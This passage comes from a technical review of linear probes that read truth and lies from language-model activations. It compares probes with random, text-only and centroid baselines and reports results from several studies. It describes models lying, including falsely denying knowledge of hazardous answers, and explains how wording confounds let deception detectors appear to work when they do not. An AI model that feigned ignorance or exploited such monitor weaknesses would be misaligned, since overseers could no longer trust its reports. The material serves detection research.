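When a baseline does much worse than the probe, the conclusion depends on the baseline. A label-free direction may fail only because something else in the data is stronger than truth, as in the experiments with planted words and opinions. The probe's score is more meaningful when random directions fail. But random directions averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets in the first study to try them on contrast pairs, so 50 per cent is often too low a baseline.

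Checks of this kind became common after John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. Their probes predicted grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe that gets 95 per cent on grammar and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its score on grammar may come largely from memorising words.

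For truth probes, one could assign each city a random label and give that label to every statement about the city, true or false. A probe that predicts these labels on new statements about the same cities can recognise the cities, and it could use this ability wherever a city's name happens to predict truth. The centroid rule could also learn these labels, because each city's activations contribute to one of the two averages, so even a simple method can memorise words. The permutation test in Vicidomini's work does not check for this, because nothing a probe could memorise in that test would help on the held-out pairs.

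### How much of the score the centroid rule reaches

Random ordering already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a fair comparison of the centroid rule with the probe looks at how far each rises above that:

share = (AUROC of centroid rule − 0.5) / (AUROC of probe − 0.5)

In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the raw centroid scored 0.871 on Mistral-7B and the trained probe scored 0.912. The centroid's margin above 0.5 was therefore 90 per cent of the probe's (0.371/0.412). On Qwen2-7B, the scores were 0.842 and 0.916, and the share was 82 per cent (0.342/0.416), the lowest among their nine models. The highest was 96 per cent, for GPT-2-Large.

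These percentages depend on the formula and the probe score used. By the bell-curve formula, which measures separation in standard deviations, the centroid rule reaches 84 per cent of the probe's separation on Mistral-7B and 73 per cent on Qwen2-7B. Cho and colleagues also report probe scores of 0.885 and 0.94 for Qwen2-7B in other comparisons, which would change the original percentage for that model to 89 or 78 per cent.

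On either scale, the centroid rule achieves most of the probe's ability to rank these answers using only two averages. Someone who claims that truth has a complicated structure that only a trained classifier can find would need other evidence. But the calculation doesn't show that either method reads truth, because the centroid rule can rely on the same confound as the probe.

Suppose activations have two coordinates that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The class means lie 0.4 apart on a coordinate that tracks truth and 2.4 apart on one that tracks some habit of wording. The centroid rule and a well-trained probe then find the same direction, and both have an AUROC of 0.96, so the centroid rule recovers 100 per cent of the probe's performance. On a new dataset where the habit is unrelated to truth, both fall to 0.52. Because the two methods score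 the same on each dataset, comparing them would not reveal that nearly all the original separation came from wording.

### Predicting truth from the wording alone

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input allows. To find the floor for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, Garg trains several classifiers on single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters, picks the best on a validation set, and measures its accuracy on held-out statements. The classifier doesn't use a language model, so its only information about the world comes from its training labels.

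On most of the datasets, the wording is little help in telling true statements from false ones. The text-only classifier got 46 per cent right on city statements, 45 per cent on their negations, and between 53 and 56 per cent on city statements joined by "and" or "or", statements about companies, and CounterFact. It did somewhat better on Spanish translations (65 per cent) and common claims (62 per cent). The translation score is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 52 to 76, but the common-claims score is clearly above chance.

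Number comparisons are the exception, with 99 per cent for "larger than" and 97 per cent for "smaller than", because a linear classifier can do the arithmetic by adding up weights. If "sixty" has a weight of 60, "seventy" 70 and the word pair "than seventy" −140, the weights for "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" add up to −10, which is 60 − 70. A negative total means the statement is false. Similar weights can handle the units. A high probe score on held-out number comparisons is therefore little evidence of what the language model represents.

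Transfer is a stricter test, because wording cues learned on one dataset seldom help on another. The table compares the accuracy of the text-only classifier with that of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes, all fitted and tested on the same pairs of datasets.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
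| Cities and negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the text-only classifier performs at about chance, while the probes are almost always right. Garg measures this gap as the share of the possible improvement over the floor that a probe achieves. If the ceiling is a perfect score, the share for the translations is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent. These two results are the best evidence in the comparison that the difference of means finds something beyond wording.

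In the bottom row, the text-only classifier gets every statement wrong. The weights that work for "larger than" give the same total when the sentence contains "smaller" instead, but the correct answer is now the opposite. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model gets only 7 per cent right, probably because it has found a direction for how much the first number exceeds the second rather than one for truth. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model is close to guessing.

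The cities row is harder to interpret. The negated dataset repeats every city statement with "not" inserted and the label reversed. A text-only classifier that has memorised which cities and countries go together gets the negated statements wrong, which is how Garg explains the floor of 0.35. The larger model's probe scores about the same, but memorised pairings may not be the cause. A probe that follows the polarity-sensitive direction of Bürger and colleagues would also reverse its predictions on negated statements.

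A low floor doesn't prove that the wording is harmless, because a better text classifier might score higher. The floor also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train deception probes on pairs in which the model's reply is the same unfinished fact, but the instruction before it calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. They exclude the instruction's own tokens from the probe because they contain the label. A text-only classifier could only guess from the reply, but it would always be right if it also saw the instruction. Attention can copy the word "deceptive" into the activations of the reply, so the floor should be computed from everything the model read.

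Garg's results for other kinds of probe show that a text-only classifier can be about as accurate as a probe. In a study of chatbots, probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from activations with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. The text-only classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, in which other models had written the users' messages to reveal those attributes. The probes may still read a real representation of the user, but their accuracy can't show that they do.

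Garg did not test TruthfulQA, the source of the centroid results above. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation, but a classifier trained on the words of the answers would be a stronger test. Until someone runs that test, part of the 90 per cent share could reflect how the correct and incorrect answers were written.

### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

Another way to test whether a probe relies on wording is to change the wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered their clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed their labels. They compared logistic regression, a small neural network and P(True), the model's own judgement, across ten models and four datasets, including TruthfulQA.

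They trained a new probe on every altered version of a dataset. If they had kept the original probe, a lower score might have meant only that the old direction no longer fitted the data. When a new probe also does badly, the altered activations separate true from false less well. The centroid rule is unlikely to avoid this problem, because it is also linear and logistic regression does badly even after retraining.

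Haller and colleagues compared the alterations on one scale by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They fitted a line relating AUROC to average perplexity, so a steeper downward slope means a less robust method. On simple true-or-false statements with Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods started with an AUROC of 0.96 or higher. The slope was −0.43 for logistic regression, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). Reading the activations was therefore somewhat more robust than asking the model, and the more flexible neural network had no advantage over logistic regression.

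The size of the slopes is hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some have absolute values above 1, which is impossible in a one-variable regression when both variables are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They also report two different slopes for the neural network on MMLU, a collection of exam questions: −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy, since AUROC fell on every dataset.

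Probes started with higher accuracy on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, but their accuracy fell at about the same rate. Probes were not more robust in larger models. The steepest slope in the comparison of models was −1.53, for Llama 3.1 70B, and the flattest was −0.07, for Gemma-3 4B. P(True), however, became slightly more robust in larger Llama models.

Two alterations did not fit the link between AUROC and perplexity. Translation clearly lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Errors in the automatic translations may partly explain this, since they can change a statement's truth value. Negation barely changed either perplexity or the neural network's AUROC. A new probe can therefore separate true from false negated statements even where a direction fitted on affirmative ones reverses.

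To be useful in practice, a probe's original direction must also keep working on the altered text. It is therefore worth testing both the original probe and a new probe trained on that text. If only the original fails, more varied training data may help, but if both fail, fitting the probe better won't solve the problem.

### A thousand random directions

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent demonstration of the random baseline, in lie detection. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that four open-weight models wrote. A reply counts as a lie when it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when not pressured to lie. A false statement that the model consistently asserts is therefore not a lie, so this task only partly overlaps with the true-or-false task.

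Each detector is compared with 1,000 random directions on the same replies, at the same layer. The random band is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the random directions' AUROCs. It shows how high an arbitrary direction can score by luck, which an average over random directions would not show.

In one of the datasets, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, as are 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Using only the text of the reply, a check that flags every denial of knowledge catches 89.9 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags 6.75 per cent of the honest answers, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.899 − 0.0675)/2, or 0.916.

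Some random directions do about as well as a supervised probe, because the same difference in wording shifts the activations along them too. At the middle layer, the upper end of the range of scores for random directions is 0.926. Since a direction and its reverse are equally likely, the lower end should be near 0.07. A supervised probe trained on honest and deceptive statements scored 0.936, which is well above 0.5 but only 0.01 above the range for random directions. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

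At layer 20, halfway down to the input, the same kind of probe scored 0.109, and a direction from earlier work that needs no labelled lies scored 0.148. Both rank honest answers above lies. A direction that responds to some feature of denials can rank either group higher, and scores this low would fall inside the random band at the middle layer, so these results do not show that the model represents lying backwards at this depth.

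To remove differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this leaves 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and the upper edge of the band falls to 0.733. Three directions based on role-play, described below, scored between 0.712 and 0.721. One of them had scored 0.912 on the full dataset, so most of that result came from how the denials were worded.

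A different label-free direction did better. Al Zami and colleagues inserted the same denials as the model's replies to 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody could answer. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This "knowledge direction" scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the band and level with the supervised probe's 0.779. It also scored above the band on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly above it on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

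The replies are identical, but the questions before them differ, so wording could still affect the test. A text classifier could tell the 60 known questions from the 60 unanswerable ones 95 per cent of the time. The knowledge direction may therefore partly reflect the kind of question, although nobody has shown that the same differences in wording also separate the lies from the honest replies.

### Trained and simple rules on new data

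Within one dataset, a trained probe usually beats simple rules because it has been fitted to that dataset. On new data, the evidence is mixed, and the result depends partly on how the new data differs from the training data.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* favours training a probe. It uses 12 datasets to test whether a probe fitted on prompts without "Bob" still gives the correct answer when the name makes the model give a wrong one. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did this best. If the name lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.35, recovering 89 per cent of the gap would raise it to 0.88. Like the share calculation for the centroid rule, this measure starts from a value other than zero, so a useless method gets no credit for guessing.

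An informal comparison of eight fitting methods on 18 datasets favoured the difference of means. It covered about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13B-chat, one for each combination of method, training dataset and layer, with ten layers tested and 400 training questions per probe. The datasets ranged from film reviews and news topics to multiple-choice science questions and the statements of Marks and Tegmark. The probe that worked best across datasets was a difference of means fitted on DBpedia. Linear discriminant analysis, which adds the covariance correction, did better than the plain difference of means on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others.

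The best probe recovered an average of 92.8 per cent of each dataset's target accuracy. In the middle and later layers, 36 per cent of all the probes recovered more than 80 per cent. These figures are inflated because guessing also recovers part of the target. If the target is 90 per cent accuracy, a coin flip recovers 56 per cent of it. A probe that recovers 80 per cent has an accuracy of 72 per cent, which is only 55 per cent of the possible gain over guessing. By the same calculation, the best probe achieved 84 per cent of the possible gain, which is still a strong result.

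The two comparisons need not conflict. In the quirky models, the questions stay similar and only the name in the prompt changes, so the corrections that logistic regression learned for interfering features probably still help. Those corrections may do harm when the test moves from news topics to number comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with their 41 training datasets.

Al Zami and colleagues go further and use no labelled lies. They had a model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. This is again a difference of means, but the role-play instructions determine the groups and which end of the direction corresponds to deception. On Llama, logistic regression trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others, while the role-play direction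 averaged 0.916.

Random characters provide a closer baseline here than random vectors, because characters differ along directions in which the activations vary. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from a published collection and repeatedly split them into groups of the same sizes. They found that 97.5 per cent of the resulting directions transferred with a score of 0.828 or lower, well below 0.916. The choice of deceptive and honest characters therefore matters on average, but random characters often did as well on the dataset of denied knowledge.

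The advantage over supervised probes is less general than it first appears:

- A probe trained on all the other datasets together, instead of one, averaged 0.850 on Llama. Without the dataset of denied knowledge, it was level with the role-play direction (0.915 against 0.917). Much of the gap therefore comes from training on a single dataset rather than from using labels.
- The role-play direction also beat single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it did worse, at 0.453 against 0.559.
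- On eight datasets from an outside competition, it averaged 0.705, which would have placed it 11th of 30. A supervised probe read at the same layer averaged 0.784 and would have come 5th.

Which rule is better may also depend on its purpose. Earlier studies suggested that logistic regression is best for detecting a behaviour, while the difference of means is better for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Bajwa and Poesio tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They found this pattern for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. They think the data explain part of the reversal. They scale the directions as Marks and Tegmark did, so the difference of means may again steer better partly because its vector is longer, but that can't explain why it steered worse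 for sycophancy.

Asking the model is still the easiest comparison to run, and probes don't always beat it. On TruthfulQA, many of the probes in the 18-dataset comparison did worse than a prompt that asked the model to be well calibrated. In the lie-detection competition, the winner of one track for methods with access to activations based its score on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. On Liars' Bench, a language model judge that read only the transcript was the strongest detector overall, but it could not detect false denials of knowledge, because the text doesn't show whether the model could have answered.
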